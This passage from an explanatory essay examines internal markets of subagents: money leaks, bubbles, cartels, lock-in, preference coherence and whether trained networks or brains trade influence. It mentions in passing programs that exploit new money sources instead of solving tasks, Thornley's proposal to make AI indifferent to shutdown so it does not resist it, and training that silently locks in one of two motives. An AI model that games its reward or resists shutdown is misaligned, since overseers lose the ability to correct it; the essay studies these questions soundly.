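In other runs, programs could get money without earning it. Sometimes newcomers received their starting capital from outside the economy, and more than once a programming error created money. Each time, the programs learned to exploit the new source and stopped cooperating to solve problems. Baum and Durdanovic don't describe how, but suppose a newcomer arrives with 10 units of new money, pays 8 for a worthless position and goes broke. The seller has gained 8 without helping to earn any reward, and it can do the same to the next newcomer. If a parent has to supply the 10 units, the parent bears the loss and soon can't afford more offspring.

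Money can also leave the economy too fast. Baum and Durdanovic found that they had to keep the tax on computation below about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, which is ten times its normal rate. Suppose 1,000 programs each execute 1,000 instructions in each of ten auctions. At the normal rate, the tax totals 10 units. At ten times that rate, it totals 100, more than the 50-unit reward for a 50-block problem, so useful programs go bankrupt along with useless ones. In Baum and Durdanovic's runs where money left too fast, the economy collapsed to essentially random programs.

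### Speculative bubbles

A market can obey both rules and still price a position far above its value if bids follow recent prices. Suppose a position is worth 10, and subagents keep reselling it without making progress. The first buyer pays 10, and each later buyer bids 10% more than the last price. After ten resales, the price is 25.9 and all ten sellers have made a profit. The last buyer collects the reward of 10 and loses 15.9, which is the sellers' combined gain. Conservation of money caps the price at what buyers can afford, but it doesn't prevent the bubble.

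The fixed bids in *Economy of Minds* avoid this. A subagent that overpays goes bankrupt, and its mistake doesn't lead existing competitors to raise their bids. The paper links the success of fixed bids to Baum's earlier finding that adaptive bids can cause bubbles, but it gives no scores for the alternatives tested and doesn't attribute their problems to bubbles.

Fixed bids also make the market slow to respond to real changes. If control that was worth 10 becomes worth 4, a subagent that bids 8 can't lower its bid, and it has to lose all its wealth before a lower bidder can replace it. Gemp and colleagues got better results with trained bidders, which suggests that adaptive bids can work with a suitable learning rule.

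### Cartels

Bankruptcy removes a lone subagent that always overbids. A cartel is harder to remove because its members' losses can be one another's gains.

Suppose subagents A and B take turns opening a task. The one that opens it pays 3 to the house, then sells control to the other for 100, a price no outsider can match. The buyer takes a shortcut that earns a reward of 5, although the outsiders could have earned 10 together.

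| | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: A opens and B buys | 100 − 3 = 97 | 5 − 100 = −95 |
| Task 2: B opens and A buys | 5 − 100 = −95 | 100 − 3 = 97 |
| Both tasks | 2 | 2 |

The payments of 100 cancel out, and the cartel survives because it collects 10 in rewards over two tasks and pays only 6 to the house. If competition drove the opening price above 5, the cartel would lose money on every task and eventually go bankrupt, however it divided the loss.

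*Economy of Minds* proves in general that a cartel is certain to disappear if it loses money to outsiders on average, and so would any smaller group that might be left after some members go bankrupt. Otherwise it may persist, or even become a monopoly. The paper has no experiment with cartels. In its main design, each subagent has one fixed bid, so A could not bid 3 in one auction and 100 in another.

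### A generalist among specialists

A rule against monopoly is even harder to write than one against cartels. Miller and Drexler point out that such a rule would have to define an industry and unfair competition. They thought the simplest approach was to build markets without protection against monopoly and see what happened.

In one experiment, *Economy of Minds* added a generalist with all four tools to the single-tool subagents in the financial research task. The generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th of 30 training tasks, then dropped back to a single subagent. By late in training, two families of specialists, one for searching company filings and one for searching the web, had grown to roughly five to eight members each.

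According to the paper, this happened because specialists developed more precise instructions. The prompt for searching filings came to include checks for the right company, fiscal year and type of total. The generalist's prompt accumulated broad advice, such as splitting the question into parts and comparing sources. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it. One test would be to give the generalist a specialist's instructions as well as all the tools.

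The result shows only that having every tool didn't produce a monopoly in one small market over 30 tasks. All the subagents ran on the same language model, so the generalist had more tools but no greater underlying ability. A generalist on a stronger model might have taken over the market, and so might this one with more training. The number of subagents in a family also doesn't show how much wealth the family holds or how often it wins.

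A specialist can also monopolize its role. In the scientific research task, descendants of a single executor were largely responsible for nine of the eleven successful training episodes. They still depended on other subagents to finish each task, but they had few successful rivals in their role.

### How early wealth can lock in

Lock-in happens when early wealth keeps a subagent in control although a better one is available. In the simplest case, the better subagent is bankrupt. Suppose High and Low bet on a coin, and each head doubles High's wealth relative to Low's. High can start with a millionth of the money and still catch up after 20 heads in a row, but if it starts with nothing, it can't bet and never catches up.

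A subagent can be shut out of an auction even if it has some money. Suppose an incumbent earns 8 from control and bids 7. A newcomer could earn 10 but has only 5, so it can't win. Since it never acts, it never earns the money it needs to compete. The incumbent can keep its position without overpaying or doing anything unfair.

A working solution can also block improvements that newcomers could afford. This helps explain why Kwee and colleagues' version of Hayek kept an unnecessary step that changed the memory bit in their maze. A new program that made the first move whatever the bit held would have removed the need for that step. But every program already bid the whole reward of 100, so the newcomer would have had to pay slightly more than 100 to win, and the next program would have paid it only 100.

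The reward was the same however many steps the animal took, so a shorter solution earned almost nothing extra. A charge for each step would make the shorter solution profitable, because the newcomer could keep the charges it saved. But the designer would have to know in advance that steps were worth saving.

### What the remedies cost

Rent removes incumbents that have stopped earning. On one part of the hardware task in *Economy of Minds*, two new subagents that summarised earlier trials failed to cover their rent and soon disappeared. But rent also removes subagents with rarely needed skills. If a subagent earns 5 once every 200 tasks, a rent of 0.05 per task costs it 10 between successes. Rent also doesn't remove an incumbent that earns enough to pay it, even if a newcomer would earn more.

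Guaranteed trials, such as the winning first bids in *Economy of Minds*, give newcomers a chance but interrupt solutions that work. In the financial task, accuracy fell below its starting level during early exploration, then improved. One trial also gives little evidence of a newcomer's worth when results depend on luck.

A larger starting allowance gives a newcomer more trials. Suppose a newcomer bids 6 for control, which earns it 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. It gains 4 per auction on average, but early losses may bankrupt it. *Economy of Minds* proves that the chance of bankruptcy falls exponentially with starting wealth. In this example, the chance is at most 41% with 10 units and at most about 1% with 50. But starting with 50 units also lets a bad newcomer last longer and do more damage before it goes bankrupt.

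Either a new subagent's parents or the system must provide its allowance. If parents pay, as in Hayek, only families that are already rich can introduce new subagents. If the system pays, other subagents may live off the newcomers' money, as they did in Baum and Durdanovic's runs. The procedure in *Economy of Minds* gives newcomers starting wealth without deducting it from their parents. A newcomer's first bid then goes to the subagent that acted before it, which could live off newcomers in the same way, although rent removes some of this money. The BRIA auction can provide allowances more safely because winning bids leave the market, so no subagent can profit by selling to a newcomer that overpays.

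Limits on influence keep the losers in the market. Suppose High and Low bet on a coin. High believes the chance of heads is 0.8, Low believes it is 0.4, and High is right. If a rule moves any wealth High holds above 90% of the total back to Low, the price can't rise above 0.76. At that price, the market's log loss exceeds High's by about 0.005 per toss for as long as High is right. If the chance of heads falls to 0.4 after 1,000 tosses, Low then needs about 6 tosses on average to match High's wealth with the limit, compared with about 880 without it.

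## Does a market of subagents have stable and coherent preferences?

Caps on wealth keep losing subagents in the market, but they don't settle what the agent as a whole wants. An agent's preferences are coherent, as the word is used here, if they meet four conditions:

- They are complete. Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- They are transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
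- They satisfy independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers an 80% chance of C and otherwise A to an 80% chance of C and otherwise B, whatever C is.
- Nobody can exploit them. No series of trades that the agent accepts leaves it certain to be worse off.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent that meets the first three conditions and a technical continuity condition acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function. Stability is a separate property, which means that the preferences stay the same over time. For example, someone who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may be coherent on each day.

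### What a market maximises

The main positive result, from Takashi Negishi's *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), is that the equilibrium outcome of a complete market maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. A trader's weight is 1 divided by the utility it would get from one more unit of money. Rich traders usually get little from another unit, so their weights are large. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the weight equals the wealth.

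At equilibrium, each trader gets the same utility from its last unit of money, whichever good it buys. Multiplying each trader's utility by its weight makes that last unit count equally for every trader, so moving a little of any good from one trader to another cannot raise the weighted sum of utilities.

Negishi used this to prove that an equilibrium exists. For any set of weights, some allocation maximises the weighted sum, and it has a corresponding set of prices. At those prices, some traders may need more than their income to buy what they are allocated. The proof lowers their weights, raises the weights of traders with money left over, and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some weights balance every budget. It assumes that neither utility nor production has increasing returns.

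If the subagents share the same beliefs, a market at equilibrium chooses as a single utility maximiser would. But the weight this maximiser gives to each subagent's utility depends on how wealth is distributed among the subagents.

### How a shift of wealth reverses a choice

*The Economy's Potential* (Goeree, 2022) shows the effect in a small economy. Suppose a robot has two subagents, Planner and Mover, which share three units of processor time and three of battery charge. Planner's utility is 2 log(processor time) + log(battery charge), and Mover's is log(processor time) + 2 log(battery charge). Planner therefore spends two thirds of its money on processor time, and Mover spends one third. If the two prices add up to 1 and Planner owns a share α of the wealth, the price of processor time is (1 + α)/3.

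| Planner's share of wealth | Price of processor time | Price of battery charge | Planner gets | Mover gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.67 processor, 2.00 battery | 0.33 processor, 1.00 battery |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 processor, 0.33 battery | 2.00 processor, 2.67 battery |

If the robot is offered a choice between a little more processor time and a little more battery charge, it takes processor time when Planner is rich and battery charge when Mover is rich. In each row, both subagents prefer a little more of the higher-priced resource, because they have already traded until their marginal valuations match the prices.

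An outsider who expects the shift can profit from it. While Planner is rich, the outsider sells the robot 0.10 units of processor time for 0.12 units of battery charge. After wealth has moved to Mover, the outsider sells the robot 0.10 units of battery charge for 0.12 units of processor time. Each trade is a gain at the robot's prices at the time, but after both trades the robot has 0.02 units less of each resource.

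The subagents could prevent this by trading claims on every future resource at the start. Their weights would then stay fixed unless their beliefs differed, in which case weight would still shift toward the subagents with more accurate beliefs, as in Critch's rule. But most internal markets sell control or shares one step at a time, and the subagents' wealth changes between steps.

### Why total demand need not look like one agent's

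Prices also affect wealth, because they determine what each subagent's possessions are worth. Suppose Planner owns all three units of processor time, Mover owns all three units of battery charge, and each now needs the two resources in fixed proportions. Planner uses two units of processor time with every unit of battery charge, and Mover uses two units of battery charge with every unit of processor time.

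If both resources cost the same, the subagents together want exactly three units of each, and the market is in equilibrium. If processor time costs twice as much as battery charge, Planner is richer and wants 2.4 units of processor time, while Mover wants 0.75, so total demand for processor time rises with its price, to 3.15 units. A rule that raises the price of whatever is scarce would then raise the price of processor time further, until battery charge was free and Mover had nothing to spend. If processor time started out slightly cheaper than battery charge, Planner would end up with nothing to spend instead.

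This market therefore has three equilibria, one balanced and two in which a single subagent gets everything it can use. Each maximises a weighted sum, but the weights differ.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how general the problem is. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is what traders want at given prices minus what is available. If there are at least as many traders as goods, and no price is too close to zero, excess demand can follow any pattern that meets three conditions:

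- It changes continuously with prices.
- It stays the same if all prices double.
- Its total value is zero, because traders pay for what they buy with what they sell.

A single consumer's demand obeys much stricter rules. So even if every subagent is rational, their combined demand may not resemble that of one rational agent. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the theorem holds even when all the traders have identical preferences, as long as their incomes differ.

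The economist W. M. Gorman showed that total demand is unaffected by the distribution of wealth only if every trader spends an extra unit of money in the same way, however rich it is. A transfer then leaves total demand unchanged, because the trader that gains money buys exactly what the other gives up. Planner and Mover fail this condition in Goeree's economy, since moving a unit of money from Mover to Planner adds a third of a unit to spending on processor time.

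Kelly bettors also fail this condition, so the prices in their market depend on how wealth is divided among them. A market for beliefs needs that dependence in order to learn.

### A committee whose members can refuse

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member always prefers having pepperoni, and the other always prefers having mushrooms. The committee changes its order only if nobody objects. It will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't swap one topping for the other.

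Such preferences are incomplete. The committee keeps whatever topping it has, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth. The topping the committee ends up with can therefore depend on which one someone offered first. But no series of trades can exploit the committee, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off.

Wentworth argues that the converse also holds. If the options are finite and the preferences contain no cycles, one can always describe an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of this kind. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the agent prefers B to A only when all of them accept the change.

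The distribution of wealth in a market is a hidden part of its state. Two markets with the same prices today may respond differently tomorrow because different subagents are rich. No subagent would agree to give its money away, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. That also explains how the outsider could profit from Planner and Mover. Both agreed to the outsider's trades, but wealth could have shifted between them through rent or a change in reward, neither of which Planner could refuse.

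### The case for a contract

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a committee with vetoes avoids sure losses but misses gains that all its members want. The example uses these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

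Suppose that on 50 evenings John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they eat mushroom 50 times and anchovy 50 times. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy 50 times and pepperoni 50 times, which raises John's total from 150 to 200 and David's from 200 to 250.

The contract is harder to write if the opportunities are unequal in number. With 20 evenings of the first kind and 80 of the second, David would lose 80 and gain only 40 if both men gave up their vetoes. Instead, John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at the signing gives David a one-in-four chance of having to do the same. The expected number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, an average of 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each man expects to gain 20.

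If the draw makes David give up his veto, the group prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, so its preferences are complete. If he keeps his veto, the group still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but it now prefers both to mushroom. If we treat that lack of preference as indifference, a utility function that scores pepperoni and anchovy equally can describe the group's preferences.

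Wentworth and Lorell argue that members have a reason to sign such contracts whenever the group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. If no such cases remain, a single utility function can describe the group. They summarize this for economists by saying that complete markets have complete preferences.

The contract must be binding, however, because John would sometimes want to withdraw. Three times out of four, David keeps his veto and John ends up 20 worse off than without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list further gaps. John and David must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find odds that both like. Bargaining over the terms may also fail. The argument also assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

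### Can foresight replace the contract?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this last point, arguing that a group that looks ahead can avoid missing gains without having complete preferences. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then pepperoni, they can agree to both swaps as one plan. They can still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni when the choice stands alone. If the group doesn't look ahead, it never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

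Thornley argues that completing the preferences may not help even in the remaining case, where a farsighted designer sets the preferences of a shortsighted agent. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of something better than A, and half the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of something better than B. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, so making it always pick A or always pick B doesn't lower that chance. The designer gains only by knowing that one kind of opportunity is more common.

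One response was that a group that plans ahead will end up with complete preferences anyway, because each choice it makes and has to stick to settles how it ranks another pair of options. That may be true of its behaviour within one series of offers, but the group need not rank the options the same way in the next series.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley had proposed training AI systems to have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. If such gaps in an agent's preferences tend to close through contracts or self-modification, the proposal may not work. Thornley's reply shows that a farsighted agent can avoid missed gains without closing these gaps, but not that training will leave them open.

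### Why maximising a product violates independence

When subagents want different things, Nash bargaining picks the outcome with the largest product of gains. Markets with fixed budgets often do the same, since Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) note that equilibrium maximises a weighted product of utilities in the cases the Eisenberg-Gale theorem covers. But a product of expected utilities can violate the independence axiom even if each subagent's preferences satisfy it.

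Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much better than either. With invented utilities, measured from what each would have without an agreement, the products are as follows:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
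| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |

The couple choose Boston over Atlanta when those are the only options. When California is likely, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already expects to do well. This reversal violates the independence axiom. The couple would also rather draw lots between Atlanta and Boston than settle on either, since a one-in-three chance of Atlanta gives a product of 10.7. An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

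The standard objection is that someone could exploit the couple by charging them a little to change their plan from "otherwise Boston" to "otherwise Atlanta". If the job then fell through and they compared the two cities again, they would pay a second time to go to Boston.

Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay again. They chose Atlanta to be fair to Alice across everything that might have happened, and that reason still holds after they learn that California is no longer possible. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay that defends the same conclusion, explains why using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. An agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. An agent can drop the second requirement and remain safe from this series of trades if it keeps the first. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice".

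Other critics say the couple never violated independence. Living in Atlanta after a fair chance at California is a different outcome from simply living in Atlanta, so a utility function can rank them differently. The essay argues in reply that no behaviour could violate independence if outcomes may include any fact about how they came about.

A group can also avoid the problem by bargaining only once. A weighted sum with a weight between 0.6 and 0.8 on Alice's utility and the rest on Bob's ranks California first, Atlanta second and Boston third. If the couple use the product to choose such weights and then keep them, they follow the same plan as before and still prefer Atlanta when the job falls through. They satisfy independence from then on, unless they use the product again whenever their prospects change.

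Whether a market of subagents has stable and coherent preferences depends largely on whether old agreements hold. Bob gets 2 in Atlanta and could get 5 in Boston, so he has a motive to reopen the decision. In an internal market that starts a new auction at every step, a subagent in his position can do so just by bidding.

A single Kelly bettor satisfies independence because it maximises the expected value of one function, the logarithm of wealth. The violation comes from multiplying the expected utilities of separate parties.

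### When a single reward supplies the goal

On the robot's grid, new money comes only from the reward at the charger, and the subagents pursue only profit. If Up grows rich and Down grows poor, the robot may take a different route, but what counts as success stays the same. Gorman's condition isn't a problem here, because a subagent's profit from a square doesn't depend on its wealth, as long as it can afford to bid.

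In the truthful equilibrium of *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, the society of agents follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, because expected reward is a utility function. The designer supplied that function, and the auction is a way to find actions that score well on it.

Before the market reaches equilibrium, its choices may not fit any utility function. For example, if each resale in a speculative bubble moved the robot one step around a loop, the robot would use up its battery and end up where it began.

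The earlier difficulty returns when there is more than one source of reward. Suppose one resident pays the robot for cleaning and another pays it for conversation. The subagents will divide the robot's time according to who pays more each week, so its apparent preferences will change with the residents' budgets.

### Agents as coalitions

Some researchers treat unfinished bargaining between subagents as normal for an agent. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Richard Ngo, formerly at OpenAI, models an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests. The agent also has the goal of making its other goals more systematic, and has to bargain with those subagents over it. External incentives influence the bargaining but don't control it.

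On this view, an agent's goals change over time but still depend on where they started. A simple early goal can keep its influence after more sophisticated ones develop, as an adult may still honour childhood ambitions. The obvious weakness, according to Ngo, is that nothing outside the agent enforces the agreements. Later versions of the agent may want to break burdensome promises that an earlier, less informed version made. He suggests that an agent might keep them because if it breaks its predecessors' commitments, it can't expect its successors to keep the ones it makes.

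In 2025 Ngo explained why he doubted that a coalition should become a single utility maximiser. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to its amount. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities either gives all the cake to one of them or leaves the split undetermined. A critic replied that this is not a problem, because the merged agent can give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If each is equally likely to be the cheaper one, each expects more than half the total cake that a fixed split would provide. Ngo answered that each would exaggerate the cost of supplying them, and that whoever learned they would get no more cake would want to leave.

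His alternative uses a different mechanism for each task. Subagents forecast through a prediction market and bid for the right to carry out plans in an auction like that of a BRIA. They vote on values, because no later event reveals which values were correct and so no market could pay out on them. One possible voting rule picks a subagent at random, with odds in proportion to its voting power, and adopts its favourite option. Subagents could then gain by agreeing on a compromise, though they would also have a reason to start from extreme demands.

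This design prevents subagents from directly using wealth earned through good forecasts to buy influence over the agent's goals. Dietrich's method of pooling beliefs and values separately does the same. But the agent violates the independence axiom whenever it prefers a fair lottery to a definite choice, and Ngo has not proved that the combined system is stable.

Hallgren (2025) writes in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that there is still no foundational theory of when a collection of parts becomes one agent with its own goals. *Hierarchical Agency* requires such a theory to treat the whole and its parts as the same kind of object, so that agents could combine into larger agents at every level. Negishi's weighted sum meets this requirement as long as the weights stay fixed, because a weighted sum of utility functions is also a utility function. A voting rule doesn't meet it by itself,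 because it produces decisions without having beliefs or goals. Ngo proposes treating the prediction market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the vote results as its goals, but he hasn't yet turned this into a formal theory.

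## Do brains or trained networks contain anything like an internal market?

Baum built a market into the Hayek machine, and *Economy of Minds* gives its subagents wealth, bids and payments. Nobody designed a market into a brain or an ordinary neural network, but some researchers see one there, partly because the usual way of training networks calculates the same numbers as a market's prices, and partly because the parts of a network or a brain seem to compete for control of behaviour.

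### Prices as gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does a simple calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training improves the weights using gradients, which measure how fast the result changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation calculates the gradients by starting at the last layer and working backward with the chain rule, which multiplies rates of change. For example, if y changes half as fast as x, and z changes twice as fast as y, then z changes as fast as x, because 0.5 × 2 = 1.

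*Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (Wentworth, 2018) shows that firms in a supply chain do the same calculation when they set prices. Its example runs from natural gas to plastic containers. In a shorter version with invented numbers, a refiner turns g units of gas into 3√g units of plastic, and a moulder turns p units of plastic into 12√p boxes, which sell for 1 each. With 9 units of gas, the refiner makes 9 units of plastic, and the moulder makes 36 boxes.

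| | Extra output from one more unit | Value of that output | Price to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moulder buying plastic | 6/√9 = 2 boxes | 1 per box | 2 |
| Refiner buying gas | 1.5/√9 = 0.5 units of plastic | 2 per unit | 1 |

Backpropagation through the same two formulas gives a gradient of 2 for plastic and 1 for gas. Moulder would buy more plastic if it cost less than 2, and less if it cost more.

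Firms can also use prices to improve their methods. Suppose better equipment could raise the coefficient 3 in Refiner's formula. Each increase of 1 would add √9 = 3 units of plastic, worth 6 at the current price, and 6 is also the gradient of the number of boxes with respect to that coefficient. In the follow-up post *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, Sudhir proves that this match holds for a chain of any length. If each firm adjusts its own methods to raise its profit at current prices, the firms together make the same changes that gradient-based training would make to a network's weights.

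Wentworth assumes that the market is at equilibrium and that no firm is big enough to affect prices. A network's gradients can also be negative, in which case the matching price is a disposal fee.

The correspondence covers prices but not wealth. Moulder earns 36 from its boxes, pays 18 for plastic and keeps 18. Refiner pays 9 for gas and keeps 9. Either firm could save its profit and use it to outbid a rival next year. A network layer has these same prices for its inputs and outputs, but it collects no profit, so it has nothing to spend on later decisions.

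### Deep and wide markets

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call an auction for control a "deep" market, because agents own a single good, the state of the world, one after another. They propose a "wide" market that divides the state into many goods. Agents buy quantities of the goods they need and transform only what they own, so several can act at once. Each agent has to value only the goods it trades; a steelmaker, for example, has to value ore but not the whole state of the world.

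The chain rule also sets the steelmaker's offer for ore here. If an extra unit of ore yields 0.5 units of steel at a price of 4 and 0.2 units of slag that cost 1 per unit to remove, the steelmaker should offer 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 for it. The prices of all the goods have to balance at the same time, and finding such prices is often intractable. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that finds them.

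They also prove that a deep market can reproduce any fully connected network of ReLU layers. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the proof, each agent applies one fixed set of weights to one layer. The first winner turns the input into the first layer's output, the second winner turns that into the second layer's output, and so on.

This works only if the right agents win, which the proof ensures by giving money only to agents whose weights match the network's. Even a layer with just ten weights, each with 100 possible values, would have 10²⁰ candidates, and the proof specifies the correct one in advance. The theorem therefore shows that a market can copy a finished network, but not that trading would ever find those weights or that anything inside a trained network trades. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't emerge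 from their construction. They expect a blind search through agents to be inefficient by comparison, and suggest letting each agent learn its own weights by backpropagation.

### Values that bid for actions

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started shard theory in 2022. Its empirical claim is that a system that learns from reward develops many "shards" rather than one overall goal. Shards are parts of the network that become active in certain situations and push toward actions that led to reward before.

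Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) gives the example of a baby who accidentally gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The taste triggers a reward that strengthens whatever computations have just run, including one that responds to a bright red disc by reaching for it. Shard theorists describe shards that are active at the same time as bidding for plans. A shard for juice would "bid" by doing whatever has previously made plans that end in juice more likely, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind.

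Udell uses competition between shards to explain why people avoid experiences that would change them. A student may turn down a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish, even though the salary would serve the student's other goals. In his account, the other shards use their influence now to keep a selfish shard from growing. But a student with one fixed set of preferences, including a preference not to be selfish, would make the same choice.

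So far the bidding is a metaphor. The theory doesn't specify what a bid consists of, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. The closest thing to wealth is what Udell calls "staying power", which a shard gains through reward. But a shard doesn't use up staying power when its preferred action is chosen, and it transfers nothing to the shards it overrides. Udell thought the programme would probably not succeed, and wrote that the experiments had not yet been done.

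### Cheese or corner

One of those experiments used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which a mouse controlled by a trained network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. A statistical formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

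They then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal values) in a layer about halfway through tracked the position of the cheese. The team replaced the values in these channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often drew the mouse toward the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese drew the mouse more effectively, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

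The experiment is good evidence that a trained network can contain several influences on one decision, and that researchers can change one of them separately. It is much weaker evidence for bidding, because a formula with fixed coefficients predicts much of the behaviour. The internal values also depend only on the maze and the positions of the mouse and cheese, so no influence can save anything from one move to the next while the trained network is running. The team's post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* says the agent's goals are not just a combination of getting cheese and going to the top right, so even the picture of two competing goals may be too simple.

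Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a kind of budget. Each position in a text divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions it can draw on. But that amount doesn't depend on how useful the position's earlier allocations were.

### Does influence build up during training?

Training changes a network's weights, so influence could still accumulate there. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed a smaller cheese-seeking network through training. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They estimated how strongly each of the network's six components would respond if a given starting position became slightly more common.

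In the first two of three phases, the components responded mainly to starting positions with the cheese above the mouse or to its left. Other directions began to matter during the transition to the third phase. Late in that phase the responses shrank although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so the network was reorganising in ways that weren't visible in its behaviour. But these measurements are of sensitivity, which can rise in one component without falling in another, so they don't record payments between components.

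A simple mathematical model comes closer to wealth. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), each action has a score that determines its probability, and training changes the score by

probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.3:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Change in score |
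|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 × 0.7 = +0.14 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 × 0.7 = +0.07 |
| C | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 × (−0.3) = −0.21 |

The changes add up to zero, as if C had paid A and B. A and B are equally good, but A gains twice as much as B because the system tries A more often. Geodesic proves that A's lead over B keeps growing as long as a worse action remains possible.

By contrast, two Kelly bettors who always make the same forecast keep the same ratio of wealth, however rich one of them is. An action in this model also doesn't spend any of its score when the system chooses it. The sum is zero because of how the scores determine probabilities, not because parts of the system transfer anything to each other.

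The same arithmetic applies to motives. Geodesic simulated two motives that led to equally good behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The motive that started with more influence ended up in control, and the training results did not show which one that was. Geodesic stresses that this does not prove language models work the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to quantify which training pressures make a trait more common, so measurements on real models may soon help.

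### Brains

A market needs a common scale for comparing different goods, and brains appear to have one. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. The researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices. Padoa-Schioppa later found that such neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can stand for a small value in one session and a large one in another. These signals measure the value of an option, not how much any part of the brain has available to bid for it.

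There is also good evidence that actions compete. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions handle tracking prey, clinging to a rock and fleeing. Each sends a signal to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia hold back all of these movements until they release the one with the strongest signal. Popular accounts call the signals "bids", but they don't describe the winner paying the losers.

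The proposal that neurons trade starts from the fact that many young neurons die unless they get enough growth factor from the cells they connect to, much as rent removes subagents without customers. Kenneth Harris suggested in 2008 that something similar guides learning. In his proposal, when a neuron's output connections grow stronger, a slow chemical signal travels back along its fibre and makes recent changes to its inputs permanent. Neurons would in effect earn stability by producing signals that other neurons use. David Balduzzi proposed a mathematical version in 2014, in which model neurons pass incentives backward, and simulated networks of them learned simple tasks. Like the neural bucket brigade, these proposals show how local payments could assign credit, but it would take experiments to show that real neurons keep and spend a balance.

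### How to tell a market from a weighting

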